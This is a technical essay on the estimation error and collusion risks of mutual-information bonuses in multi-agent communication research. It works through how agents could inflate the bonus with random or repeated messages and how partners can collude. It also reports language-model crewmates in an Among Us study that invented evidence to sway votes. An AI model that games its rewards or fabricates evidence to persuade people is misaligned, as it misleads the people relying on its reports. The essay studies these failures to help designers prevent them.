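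An agent can also increase the estimate's error by leaving the designer with fewer samples, for instance by ending episodes early. Staying silent has the same effect if the score ignores silent rounds, as the signalling score in *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* does. An agent that babbles in 100 of 1,000 rounds and stays silent in the rest raises the estimate's error from 0.04 to 0.48 nats.

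Repetition has the same effect, because the formulas assume independent samples. If the random agent keeps each symbol and action for ten steps, its 1,000 steps contain only 100 independent draws. The estimate is again about 0.48 nats, although the designer counts 1,000 samples.

All of this follows from the formula. Paninski and the researchers who studied the learned estimators below did not train communicating agents, and the two communication studies in this section measured signalling but did not reward it. None of these studies reports a policy that learned to exploit an estimation error.

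### When every message is different

The error is largest when no message ever repeats. Each message then occurs with exactly one action, so the plug-in H(A|M) is zero and

estimated I(M;A) = H(A) − 0 = H(A).

The mutual-information estimate can be high even if the messages are random. An agent with four equally common actions could send a random 32-bit string each round. There are about four billion such strings, so the ones sent over 1,000 rounds will almost certainly all differ. The estimate is then ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the same as for an agent that announces every action truthfully.

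*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* tried vocabularies of this size, using strings of up to 32 bits, and in two of its three tasks the longest strings earned the highest reward of any discrete messages.

The problem is worse for messages made of real numbers, because two of them rarely match exactly. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* restricts its signalling score to discrete messages because, according to its appendix, continuous messages are often unique, which would give a normalised score of 1 however the agents used them. The mutual information itself would equal the action entropy. The paper's discrete scores are probably sound, because with 10,000 test digits and at most 16 distinct messages of any one size, the first-order error is roughly 0.01 nats before normalisation.

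The appendix suggests clustering continuous messages before scoring them. Merging messages cannot raise the true mutual information, so using few clusters gives a conservative score. But Paninski requires the grouping to be fixed before seeing the sample. If the designer adjusts the clusters until they separate the actions, the score will again reflect chance patterns in the sample.

### A predictor that memorises

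When messages are too varied to estimate mutual information by counting, designers usually train a network to estimate it. The Barber-Agakov lower bound, H(A) plus the average of log q(a|m), holds when the average is taken over all possible rounds and the predictor q was fixed beforehand, so it does not cover a predictor scored on the rounds it was trained on.

With the random 32-bit strings, a large enough network can memorise which action followed each one. Its average log-probability on those rounds is then close to 0, so the estimated lower bound is about 1.39 nats, even though the true mutual information is 0. On new strings the same network can only guess. If it guesses confidently, giving 97% to one action and 1% to each of the others, its average log-probability is about −3.5 nats and the bound falls to about −2.1 nats.

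*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) compares this bound with several others. Its stated assumptions are unlimited data and no overfitting, so the analysis leaves out overfitting to limited data, the case a speaker could exploit.

### Contrastive estimates and their cap

A contrastive estimate replaces the prediction with a matching task. The designer trains a network, called a critic, to score how well each message fits each action in a batch of K rounds, then converts each message's scores into probabilities over the K actions. The estimate is ln K plus the average log-probability of the action that went with the message. If the critic cannot tell the actions apart, it gives each a probability of 1/K, and the estimate is zero.

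A probability cannot exceed 1, so the second term is never positive and the estimate never exceeds ln K. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) gives this derivation. Poole and colleagues prove that the contrastive estimate is a lower bound on mutual information. In their tests with a batch of 64, the estimate levels off at the cap of ln 64, or 4.16 nats.

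The ln K cap matters little when the bonus covers only ten actions, because their mutual information with messages can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. It matters when the bonus pairs messages with long histories. Above ln K, a more informative speaker gets no extra reward. This weakens the incentive to be informative but doesn't reward noise.

A critic can also memorise, and the cap does not prevent this. Suppose the messages are random strings again, with a batch of 64 rounds and four equally common actions. A critic that has memorised every message-action pair still can't distinguish the 16 rounds that share an action, so it gives the correct round a probability of 1/16. The estimate is ln 64 − ln 16 = ln 4, the same false 1.39 nats as before.

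### Estimates that can overshoot

MINE, short for Mutual Information Neural Estimator, removes the cap. It also trains a critic f, using real pairs of message and action and mismatched pairs in which the two come from different rounds. The estimate, based on an inequality by Donsker and Varadhan, is

average of f over real pairs − ln(average of e^f over mismatched pairs).

This estimate never exceeds the mutual information when its averages are exact, but Poole and colleagues point out that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound when the averages are computed from samples. The logarithm of a sample average tends to be too low, so subtracting it tends to make the estimate too high.

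*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows how large the error in the estimate can be. Suppose the critic gives a score of F to every real pair in the sample and 0 to every mismatched one. The estimate is then F, so a critic that scores real pairs at 50 produces an estimate of 50 nats. But the true average of e^f over mismatched pairs, where f is the critic's score, could be dominated by rare pairs that the sample missed, since an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in N draws. Allowing for that risk, one can safely claim at most ln N nats, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

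Unlike continuous actions, discrete actions limit how high the estimate can go. If the designer makes mismatched pairs by shuffling four equally common actions among the same messages, a quarter of the mismatched pairs will be identical to real pairs, so the estimate for random strings rises no higher than ln 4.

McAllester and Stratos go on to prove a limit on any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the bound is guaranteed to hold with probability at least 0.99 for every distribution, then given at least 50 samples from any distribution, it will be at most 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 0.96. For 1,000 samples, that limit is 18.8 nats. They also prove a tighter limit of ln N for lower bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, even when one of the two distributions is fully known. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019)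 notes that the sample therefore has to grow exponentially with the information. A method can still output a larger estimate, which may be right, but without a guarantee that holds for every distribution.

A related estimate by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (NWJ) is correct on average if the critic is ideal and fixed in advance. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that with such a critic its variance is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true information in nats and n is the number of mismatched pairs. The paper proves the same lower bound for MINE as n grows large. At 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation is at least 0.08 nats when I is 2 and 4.7 nats when I is 10. This noise should mostly average out over a long training run, but a designer who keeps the run with the highest score will be selecting partly for favorable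 noise.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) describes a family of bounds that runs from Donsker-Varadhan, the tightest, to NWJ, the loosest. That ranking assumes exact averages, so it isn't a reason to prefer MINE as a reward.

Song and Ermon reduce the noise by clipping e^f, where f is the critic's output, between e^(−τ) and e^τ before averaging it over mismatched pairs. If the designer also trains the critic to maximise the clipped estimate, the critic can inflate it. With τ = 5, a critic that outputs 50 for every pair, real or mismatched, produces an estimate of 50 − 5 = 45 nats even when messages and actions are independent. Without clipping, the same critic produces an estimate of 0. This example is calculated from their formula, and they did not observe it. They train their own critic to estimate how much likelier each pair is than chance,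 which does not reward a large constant output.

### What the remedies leave open

The table compares the expected values, in nats, of four scores on 100 independent rounds with ten equally common actions, calculated from the formulas. The Miller-Madow correction adds (m̂ − 1)/(2N) to each plug-in entropy, where m̂ is the number of different values in the sample. The shuffled score is the plug-in estimate after the designer randomly reassigns the messages to rounds. The last column assumes that the designer knows H(A) and tests the predictor on new episodes.

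| Speaker | True value | Plug-in | Miller-Madow | Plug-in minus shuffled | Held-out predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random symbols | 0 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0 | at most 0 |
| One symbol for each action | 2.30 | 2.26 | 2.30 | 1.78 | up to 2.30 |
| Unique random strings | 0 | 2.26 | 2.30 | 0 | at most 0 |
| The action's symbol plus a unique serial number | 2.30 | 2.26 | 2.30 | 0 | up to 2.30 |

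Bias correction doesn't help when every message is unique. No pair of message and action repeats either, so the corrections to H(M) and H(M,A) are equal and cancel. Any method that estimates each entropy separately from counts alone has this problem. Paninski finds that in extremely sparse data, Miller-Madow recovers only half a nat of the missing entropy, and the jackknife, another standard correction, recovers only one nat. He also proves that no consistent estimator exists if the number of samples grows more slowly than the number of possible values raised to some power below 1.

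Subtracting the shuffled score removes the reward for random strings, because they score just as well after shuffling. Song and Ermon apply the same principle when they test estimators, requiring each one to return zero for independent variables. However, the subtraction overcorrects when the result is used as a reward bonus. The perfect code loses 0.48 nats even though its estimate had no error to correct, and the speaker that adds a serial number to a useful message earns no bonus.

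The agent that holds each symbol and action for ten steps can still earn reward from the estimation error after the shuffled score is subtracted. Shuffling single steps breaks up its repetitions, so the shuffled score is about 0.04 while the original is 0.48, which leaves a reward of about 0.44. The designer can avoid this by pairing the messages of one episode with the actions of another, step by step. If episodes have equal lengths, this also cancels any correlation that comes only from the time step, since two agents that follow the same timetable will match across episodes too.

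Testing the predictor on held-out episodes is the only remedy in the table that ranks all four speakers correctly. The data should be split by episode because neighbouring steps are often near-copies of each other. The designer also has to keep supplying new episodes, since a speaker repeatedly rewarded on the same ones can adapt to them. As with any predictor-based bonus, the reward for a new code comes late, and the serial-number speaker has to wait for its reward until the predictor learns to ignore the number. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* describes no held-out split for the classifier used in its signalling score. The classifier's accuracy rises with the length of the bit strings, which could reflect richer messages or easier memorising. Rewards in the same task also rose with length, so richer messages are probably at least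 part of the reason.

The designer must take the same care with H(A). McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information as the loss of a predictor without the message minus the loss of one with it. They found this more accurate than the lower bounds in synthetic tests, but the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. As with the conditional bonus, it can be too high if the predictor without the message is poor.

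When the designer has access to the speaker's policy, using its message probabilities is often better than counting messages. Poole and colleagues show that known message probabilities give lower and upper bounds on the mutual information between message and history without training a critic. The positive-signalling loss of Eccles and colleagues also uses these probabilities, averaging the speaker's message policy over a batch. If a speaker sends random strings regardless of what it has seen, this calculation gives a mutual information of exactly zero at any batch size.

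Ten times the data cuts the first-order error of the plug-in estimate to a tenth. Larger batches help contrastive estimates much less, since ten times the batch raises the cap by 2.3 nats and requires scoring a hundred times as many pairs. Poole and colleagues propose a compromise between the contrastive and NWJ estimates, with a cap of ln(K/α) for a setting α between 0 and 1. At K = 64 and α = 0.01 the cap is 8.8 nats, but the estimate is noisier. None of their estimators had both low noise and low bias when the information was large and the batch small. A speaker's policy also changes as it learns, so a batch collected over a longer time mixes old behaviour with new.

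Limiting the vocabulary gives the strongest guarantee for a plug-in bonus. Paninski proves that the plug-in estimate of entropy, computed from N independent samples of a variable with m possible values, is too low by at most ln(1 + (m − 1)/N) on average. The average error in mutual information is therefore at most ln(1 + (|M||A| − 1)/N) for any policy, where |M| is the number of symbols and |A| is the number of actions. With ten symbols, ten actions and 1,000 independent rounds, this bound is 0.09 nats.

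The effect of vocabulary size depends on the task. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, agents that had to pull different levers, or corner prey together, generally received less reward with small vocabularies. When three walking robots carried a package, they did worse with longer bit strings, and worse with a vocabulary of 256 separate symbols than with no communication.

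A limit also has to cover everything the listener can observe. In *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels*, four agents each saw a quarter of a handwritten digit and could send 0, 1, 2 or 4 bits. Agents that chose the length of their messages but could fill them only with zeros did better than agents that chose the content while the length was random. Counting the different lengths, the channel allowed 23 different messages, rather than the 16 possible with exactly four bits.

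## Collusion between speaker and listener

A bonus based on mutual information rewards any dependence between messages and actions, useful or not, even when held-out data and a small vocabulary make the estimate accurate. A speaker and a listener that both gain from the bonus can collude, which here means adapting together in ways that raise the bonus without serving the task. Collusion in this sense doesn't imply intent, since each agent may be following only its own reward.

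### Three pairs with the same bonus

Suppose a fair coin sets a hidden bit s, which only the speaker sees. The speaker sends a message m, either 0 or 1, and the listener should choose the action a = s.

| Pair | I(M;A), bits | I(M;s), bits | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker sends a random bit, listener copies it | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Speaker sends s, listener does the opposite | 1 | 1 | 0% |
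| Speaker sends s, listener copies it | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In every pair, the action has 1 bit of uncertainty and the message removes all of it. Conditioning on the listener's view does not change this, because the listener sees only the message. CIC also gives 1 bit in each row if it weights the symbols by how often the speaker uses them overall.

A signalling bonus, which rewards I(M;s), would rule out the random speaker but not the inverting listener. With only these bonuses, a pair is as likely to end up inverting as copying, because swapping the names of the two actions leaves both scores the same. The inverting pair is easy to repair by flipping the listener's output, but the random speaker's messages contain no information about s to recover.

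### Agents rewarded only for influence

*Reinforced Natural Language Interfaces via Entropy Decomposition* (Wu, 2021) tests a similar reward in a game where the hidden bit is which of two images is the target. Both agents see the images, from different viewpoints, but only the speaker is told which one is the target. The speaker describes it in at most 15 English words, and the listener picks an image. The speaker starts from a language model pre-trained on unrelated text and learns from human descriptions, which it requests when it is uncertain what to say.

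Wu then added two rewards for the speaker, the task reward and an influence reward that scored each word by how far it moved the listener's probabilities for the two images. Speakers trained with both rewards did best. Those trained with the influence reward alone did worst, below speakers that had learned only from human descriptions. Wu's explanation is that mutual information is large whenever messages affect the listener's choice, even if the effect hurts task performance.

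Wu shows the comparison only as learning curves, without final success rates. The best rate reported for the full method with the artificial listener is 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Wu does not describe what the influence-only speakers said, so the explanation fits the result but remains untested.

The listener in this experiment learned from task reward alone, so only the speaker adapted to the bonus. Jaques and colleagues had argued that such a listener prevents the speaker from earning an influence bonus with unhelpful messages, because it responds only to messages that help. Wu's result and the failure of the influence reward in Eccles and colleagues' digit task both count against that argument.

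Rewarding each word separately also creates a loophole. A complete message can give at most 1 bit of information, on average, about a choice between two images. But a speaker could collect the reward several times by switching the listener's guess back and forth. Each word that moves the listener from 90% confidence in one image to 90% confidence in the other earns 2.5 bits, whichever image is correct. This follows from the formula, and Wu does not report it.

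In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) rewarded both agents, at first without giving them a task. The two agents move around a circle and detect only contact. Each can touch the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a constant distance. Both agents detect contact when they touch each other, but when one touches the other's shadow, only the agent doing the touching detects it.

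The agents' movements serve as messages because there is no separate message channel. An agent earns an influence reward when the contacts it makes by moving predict the contacts it detects afterwards while standing still. It earns an "impressionability" reward when the contacts it detects while standing still predict those it makes next. Both rewards are estimates of mutual information over the last 20 short stretches of behaviour, but they include only what the newest five stretches add.

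Over five runs, the agents came to touch each other far more than the object or the shadow, in repeated cycles of contact and separation. The fixed object offered no reward because it could not respond. In a typical run, the agents later made fewer contacts while their rewards kept rising, because the reward depends on how systematic the contacts are, not how many there are. Removing the impressionability reward did not reduce contacts, because the agents took turns influencing each other.

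Fernando and colleagues wanted this behaviour because they were studying a possible human drive to interact for its own sake, and they gave the agents no task. The experiment still shows that two agents can learn to earn an influence bonus from each other without communicating about anything else. Fernando and colleagues note that if agents earn reward just for behaving alike, both can maximise it by doing nothing, so the researchers required changes in contact.

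They then added a task reward for one agent only. In each episode, that agent saw a hidden bit and earned 1 for every step its partner spent in the matching half of the circle, and lost 1 for every step in the other half. The partner neither saw the bit nor earned anything from the task. Without the mutual-information rewards, the partner did not cooperate. With those rewards, the informed agent learned to lead its partner to the correct half. Performance fell without the impressionability reward.

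The bonus helped with the task by giving the informed agent a way to reward its partner. Fernando and colleagues describe the result as one agent rewarding the other through interaction to guide or manipulate it. An agent could use the same rewards to get its partner to do something the designer does not want.

### Overfitting between partners

A speaker and listener can also adapt to each other too closely when they earn only the task reward. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, studied this in Lewis games, a family of signalling games named after the philosopher David Lewis. In their version, the speaker describes an object X, and the listener gives a probability ρ(x|m) to each object x the message m could mean. The loss is the average of −log ρ for the true object. It splits exactly into two parts:

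loss = H(X|M) + average of D(ρ*(x|m) ‖ ρ(x|m)).

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and ρ* is the interpretation of an ideal listener that knows the speaker's code. The first part, the information loss, is zero when every message identifies one object. The second part, the co-adaptation loss, is zero when the actual listener interprets messages as the ideal listener would.

The hidden-bit pairs that fail differ in how their loss divides between information loss and co-adaptation loss. If the listener puts 99% probability on its chosen answer, the pair with the random speaker has an information loss of 1 bit and a co-adaptation loss of 2.33 bits. The inverting pair has no information loss and a co-adaptation loss of 6.64 bits. The successful pair has no information loss and a co-adaptation loss of 0.01 bits.

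Rita and colleagues measured the two parts in trained agents by freezing the speaker and training a new listener, the probe, on its messages until the probe stopped improving. The probe's remaining loss estimates the information loss, and the amount by which the original listener's loss exceeds it estimates the co-adaptation loss.

The objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, giving a million possible objects, and the agents trained on 4,000 of them. The information loss soon fell to almost zero on both training objects and new ones. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on training objects but rose on new ones, because the partners were learning to understand each other about the training objects in a way that did not generalize.

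Rita and colleagues then changed how the listener trained. In the standard method, the listener learns continuously alongside the speaker. They instead either regularized the listener or reset it after every speaker update and retrained it for a limited time.

| Listener training | Score on new objects | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
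| Continuous, with weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| Continuous, with weight decay and no layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Reset, then trained until validation score stops improving | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Reset, then trained for the best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

(Topographic similarity measures how well distances between messages match distances between objects. Weight decay keeps network weights small, and layer normalisation rescales a layer's outputs.)

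A separate listener, trained with early stopping, produced the scores on new objects, so the low score of 0.58 is evidence that the code was poor and not only that a listener read it badly. The code had become poor because the speaker was adapting to an overfitted listener. Regularizing the speaker did not help in the same way. The pattern also held for photographs when training data were scarce. Resets with early stopping raised the score from 0.39 to 0.69 with 1% of a set of celebrity faces, but only from 0.94 to 0.97 with the full set.

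These agents received no correlation bonus, but one experiment comes close to testing one. Rita and colleagues trained the speaker on an estimate of the information loss alone. Since H(X) is fixed, lowering this loss is the same as raising I(M;X), which the signalling bonus rewards. The speaker scored 15 points lower on new objects than with the standard loss. Some pressure to suit the listener therefore improves the code, although too much causes overfitting.

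### Success with opposite meanings

Partners can also succeed at the task every time and still disagree about what the signals mean. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents took turns as sender and receiver in a game with two states, red and green, and two actions, opening and closing a switch. The sender saw the state but not the action, and the receiver saw the signal but not the state. Neither knew which action suited which state, and they learned only from a shared reward.

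Suppose the correct action is to open a switch for red and close it for green. Agent A sends signal x when it sees red, and agent B responds by opening the switch. When B sees green, it also sends x, and A responds by closing the switch. Both exchanges succeed, although A and B react to x in opposite ways.

To detect such cases, Kondylidis and colleagues counted how often the receiver did what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal. They call this meeting the sender's intent. After 10,000 rounds, they changed which agents could interact and trained them for another 10,000. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs, and the maximum reward is 1.

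| First phase | Reward | Intent met | Change | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 0.49 | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all pairings | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three agents, one pairing barred | 0.99 | 0.50 | The barred pair may interact | 0.71 |

In about 40% of the two-agent runs, the receiver always did what the sender intended, and in another 40% it never did. Pairs with shared meanings could successfully include a newcomer. Most of the loss after the change came from pairs with opposite meanings.

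A third agent, C, prevents A and B from giving a message x opposite meanings if it interacts with both of them. C would have to open the switch when A sends x and close it when B sends x, but it cannot tell from x who sent it. If B and C never interact, C can use x as B does, so A and B can still give it opposite meanings. Four agents in two groups that interacted only across groups had the same problem.

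Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a population needs at least three agents and that all of them must be able to interact. The second condition is stricter than necessary for larger groups. Five agents in a ring, each interacting only with its neighbours, would also need shared meanings to succeed with every neighbour, because opposite meanings cannot alternate around a ring with an odd number of agents.

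These agents were not colluding in the sense used here, because they earned only the task reward, with no bonus, and did the task perfectly. But the result limits what a designer can conclude from high task reward, especially about whether the agents will understand anyone else.

### Mixing in the task reward

The simplest remedy for collusion is to add the bonus to the task reward with a limited weight, as *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* does. Wu's results support this. After training on 270 human descriptions, the speaker could name colours but could not describe positions clearly until the influence reward was included.

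In the hidden-bit game, any amount of task reward is enough to rank the three pairs correctly, but this no longer holds if the bit is uneven. Suppose s is 1 in 90% of rounds, the task reward is 1 for a right answer, and the bonus is β per bit of I(M;A). An honest pair is always right, but it uses the symbol 0 in only 10% of rounds, so I(M;A) is just 0.47 bits. A pair can get a larger bonus by sending and obeying 0 in some rounds where s is 1.

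This increases the total reward once β exceeds 0.32. At β = 0.5, the best policy uses 0 in 20% of rounds and earns a total reward of 1.26, compared with 1.23 for the honest pair. The listener is then right 90% of the time, which it could also achieve without a channel by always answering 1.

Annealing, or lowering the bonus weight during training, removes this incentive by the end. It can also let a pair escape a bad convention. Suppose the inverting pair has a fair bit and the agents earn 0.5 per bit for signalling and for listening. If the speaker starts to send the opposite symbol in some rounds, task success rises, but its messages become less predictable from s and the signalling bonus falls. The total reward stays below its starting value until the speaker has switched in half the rounds. At a weight of 0.05, the drop is almost too small to matter. These are calculations, not training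 results, and a nearly deterministic policy may still change too slowly to escape.

Mixing and annealing also don't prevent a speaker and listener from converging on a poor solution. *Zero-Shot Generalization using Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Emergent Protocols* calls one such solution undercoverage, in which the speaker's messages don't distinguish enough situations and the listener learns a fixed sequence of actions that still earns some reward.

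The task reward can't correct an arbitrary code if that code already solves the task. In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) prove that arbitrary codes can be optimal in discrimination games, where the listener sees several candidates and must pick the one the speaker saw. Suppose the designer assigns inputs to messages at random, using each message equally often. Inputs that share a message need have nothing in common, but a listener that knows the assignment can still check which candidate goes with the message. With ten messages and one wrong candidate, the two candidates share a message 10% of the time. The listener has to guess only in those cases, so it is right 95% of the time overall.

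The opposite result has been proved for reconstruction games, where the loss is the distance between the listener's guess and the original input. Every optimal code gives the same message to inputs that are more alike than average, provided that the listener can compute any function and at least one available code groups inputs this way.

The trained reconstruction and discrimination agents differed less than the theory allows. Ben Zion and colleagues measured how much the inputs behind each message varied, compared with a random assignment that kept the number of inputs per message the same. On handwritten digits, the variation was 64% lower for reconstruction agents and 31% lower for discrimination agents. On images of simple shapes, the reductions were 48% and 18%. The discrimination agents' codes were therefore loose but not entirely arbitrary. On the shapes, these agents also identified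 the right image more often than the reconstruction agents did, 62% of the time compared with 32%, so a designer who looked only at task success would have preferred the looser code.

### Resetting or freezing the listener

Limiting the listener's convergence keeps the speaker from relying on the quirks of one overtrained listener. In experiments by Rita and colleagues, a reset listener needed about 50 to 250 training steps after each speaker update. With fewer, it couldn't do the task, and with more, it overfitted. Early stopping finds the right point automatically, but it needs validation data, and retraining a listener after every update takes a lot of computation. Weight decay without layer normalisation gave most of the benefit with much less computation.

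Resetting the listener doesn't remove the incentive to collude if the new listener earns the same bonus. In the hidden-bit game, a new listener paired with the random speaker can earn the full one-bit bonus by learning to copy or invert the message. A listener trained only on task reward gains nothing from doing either. Even then, a reset doesn't guarantee a natural code, because a new listener can learn an arbitrary assignment given enough time.

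A designer can instead freeze the listener so that it can't adopt a new convention. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, compared a listener that learned alongside the speaker with one trained beforehand on human-written captions and then frozen. In their game, too, the speaker describes one of two images. They expected the frozen listener to reduce language drift, in which words move away from their ordinary meanings as agents optimise a reward.

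The speaker can still adapt to a frozen listener's mistakes. If the listener happens to pick the right image after an ungrammatical string that a person would not understand, the speaker gets the same reward as for a clear description.

To limit this, Lazaridou and colleagues also froze the speaker's captioning model. The model proposed 20 captions for the target, and the speaker learned only which one to choose. Speakers trained this way communicated better with human partners than those trained with the other methods they tried. The choice of caption still leaves room for a private code, since picking one of 20 captions can convey up to 4.3 bits and identifying one of two images takes only 1. If the listener also learns, the pair could agree that captions that start with a certain name refer to the busier image, even if every caption is fluent and true.

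### Populations and unfamiliar partners

Rotating partners makes a private code less useful, because an agent is soon paired with others that don't share it. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) describes the usual method, which picks one of N speakers and one of N listeners at random for each training step. One assumption it lists is that agents can't tell who their partner is. If they could, a listener could keep a separate code for each speaker. In the switch game, agent C could then respond to x in one way for A and in another for B, and opposite meanings would survive in a group of three.

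Hiding speakers' identities may not be enough, since their messages can reveal who they are. If ten speakers each use different symbols, a listener can learn all ten codes without being told who is speaking. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila et al., 2026) argues that agents must both speak and listen for a model to fully capture how communities form conventions, since conventions spread when individuals reproduce the signals they observe.

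Their remedy is to have every agent both speak and listen, and to train the listener partly to imitate the symbol it has just heard. Populations trained this way converged on one convention. Toquebiau and colleagues measure this convergence directly by calculating how likely two agents are to use the same symbol for the same scene. They also found that more conventional languages were easier to learn. The pairs with opposite meanings showed that taking turns is not enough by itself, so the population also needs enough mixing between partners.

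How long each pair stays together matters too. *To Populate is To Regulate* (2019) treats the number of agents, the number of partners for each agent and the number of training steps per pairing as separate settings. It also allows a pairing to last until the two agents reach a chosen level of success. A long pairing could give them time to rebuild a private code before they move on, so short pairings should protect better against collusion. This is an inference from the method, not a finding of the paper.

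A population can also collude as a whole. If every speaker sends random bits and every listener copies them, any speaker can work with any listener, and each pairing earns the full bit of I(M;A). Rotating partners does not disrupt this convention. Testing with unfamiliar partners would not reveal it either if the designer measured the bonus instead of task success, which would still be 50%.

Tests with new partners are most useful when those partners come from outside the training population. Fernando and colleagues expect their agents' policies to fail with unfamiliar partners, and suggest training with randomly chosen partners, which they have not tried. Wu tested the speakers with people as listeners. The speakers that requested the fewest human descriptions did best with the artificial listener, but people listening to them picked the right image only 70% of the time, compared with 86%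 for the speakers that requested the most. When the speakers had no human descriptions, people's accuracy was at chance level.

Wu suggests that the artificial listener did worse with the second group because those speakers spent longer in language training, so their messages kept changing while the listener was learning. The reversal is therefore not clear evidence of a private code. But a designer who tested only with the artificial listener would have chosen the speakers that people understood less well.

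Pairs that trained separately can solve the same task with opposite codes, so failure with a stranger does not prove collusion either. The probe that Rita and colleagues used can separate these cases. With the hidden bit, a new listener trained on the task would reach 100% with any truthful speaker, even one whose own partner inverts every message, but only 50% with the random speaker. A designer can likewise test the listener by training a new speaker for it. The listener that copies random bits would pass because it does whatever the message indicates, so the fault in that pair lies with the speaker. The probe is too slow to run at every training step, and it can reveal a code's failures only in the situations the designer tests.

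## Rewarding what the listener learns about the truth

All three pairs in the hidden-bit game earn the full correlation bonus because the bonus doesn't depend on whether the listener's choice matches the hidden bit. A designer who knows the bit during training can instead reward the speaker only for moving the listener's belief towards the truth. One version of this reward is the increase in the probability that the listener gives to the true answer, and another is the increase in the logarithm of that probability.

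Suppose the listener starts at even odds and each message makes it certain of its answer. The last column raises any probability below 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

| Pair | Correlation bonus, bits | Average change in probability | Average change in log-probability, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random speaker, listener copies | 1 | 0 | −5.6 |
| Truthful speaker, listener does the opposite | 1 | −0.5 | −12.3 |
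| Truthful speaker, listener copies | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Both scores favour the successful pair, even without a task reward.

The score needs to measure the change in the listener's belief. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model to explain which image is the right choice, then shows the explanation, without the final answer, to a frozen listener. If the listener gives the correct image probability p, the model receives half of max(0, p − 0.5), in addition to rewards for its own answer and its formatting. If the listener would have reached 0.9 without the explanation, the model therefore receives 0.2 for an explanation that adds nothing. Subtracting the probability the listener gave before seeing the explanation removes that reward.

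### Beliefs about the imposter

Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) use the change in belief as a reward in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models to play Among Us, a game in which four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while a disguised fifth player, the imposter, tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, each living player speaks twice and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks.

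Before the discussion and between messages, the program polls each living crewmate on whom it would vote for and records the probabilities. These polls don't affect the game. The speaker's reward is the change in the sum of the probabilities that the crewmates give to the true imposter. For example, if three crewmates give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the speaker's reward is 0.6. Apart from discounting, a speaker can't gain reward by swinging its listeners back and forth, because it loses as much when they move away from the truth as it gains when they move back.

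A separate listening loss trains the crewmates' beliefs. At each poll, this loss is the negative log of the probability that a crewmate gives to the true imposter. A crewmate that changes its vote in response to meaningless messages increases this loss on average, so the loss discourages the arbitrary obedience that a correlation bonus allows.

The listening loss seems to have produced most of the improvement. Training on it alone raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.20 to 0.62. Without it, reinforcement learning on game results did better than the untrained model but left the crewmates poor at identifying the imposter. Even when Sarkar and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to listen, training on game results soon made it vote for every player with equal probability.

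Adding the listening loss to reinforcement learning raised the win rate a lot, and adding the speaking reward raised it a little more. The full method won twice as often as reinforcement learning alone. Sarkar and colleagues explain the small contribution of the speaking reward by noting that the models already shared their suspicions without it. A pre-trained language model starts with a code that its partners understand, so it has less need of a bonus to begin communicating than agents with meaningless symbols. (There were only three training runs per method.)

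### Silence, stray tokens and invented evidence

Rewarding true beliefs did not prevent every degenerate solution. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to say nothing during discussions, so only the imposter spoke and everyone voted it out. They also sometimes waited in the starting room, so that they would either see the murder or suspect whoever left. With these conventions, the crewmates won nearly every game in the first round of training, but the conventions would fail against an imposter that knew about them.

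A truth-based reward can't rule out the silence convention, because the silence helps crewmates identify the imposter. The reward for winning also favours the convention, so the speaking reward may not have caused it.

Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by freezing one crewmate, which kept talking whatever the others did. The formula could still reward the convention to some extent, because silence from the other crewmates narrows the suspects to two speakers, or to one if the imposter has killed the frozen crewmate. The researchers report no such behaviour after the fix.

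They describe two other failures in discussions:

- The models drifted into random tokens after a few rounds of training if the penalty for moving away from the original language model was too small. Careful tuning of the penalty prevented this.
- The models put the special tokens for game actions into their messages, because training had made those tokens more likely everywhere. An extra loss for predicting the next observation preserved their ordinary language.

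The researchers did not find a way to stop crewmates from inventing evidence, which they often did to persuade the others to eject the true imposter. In one sample game, the imposter lost the vote even though a crewmate had reported the wrong room for the body and claimed the victim was a player who was still alive and spoke next.

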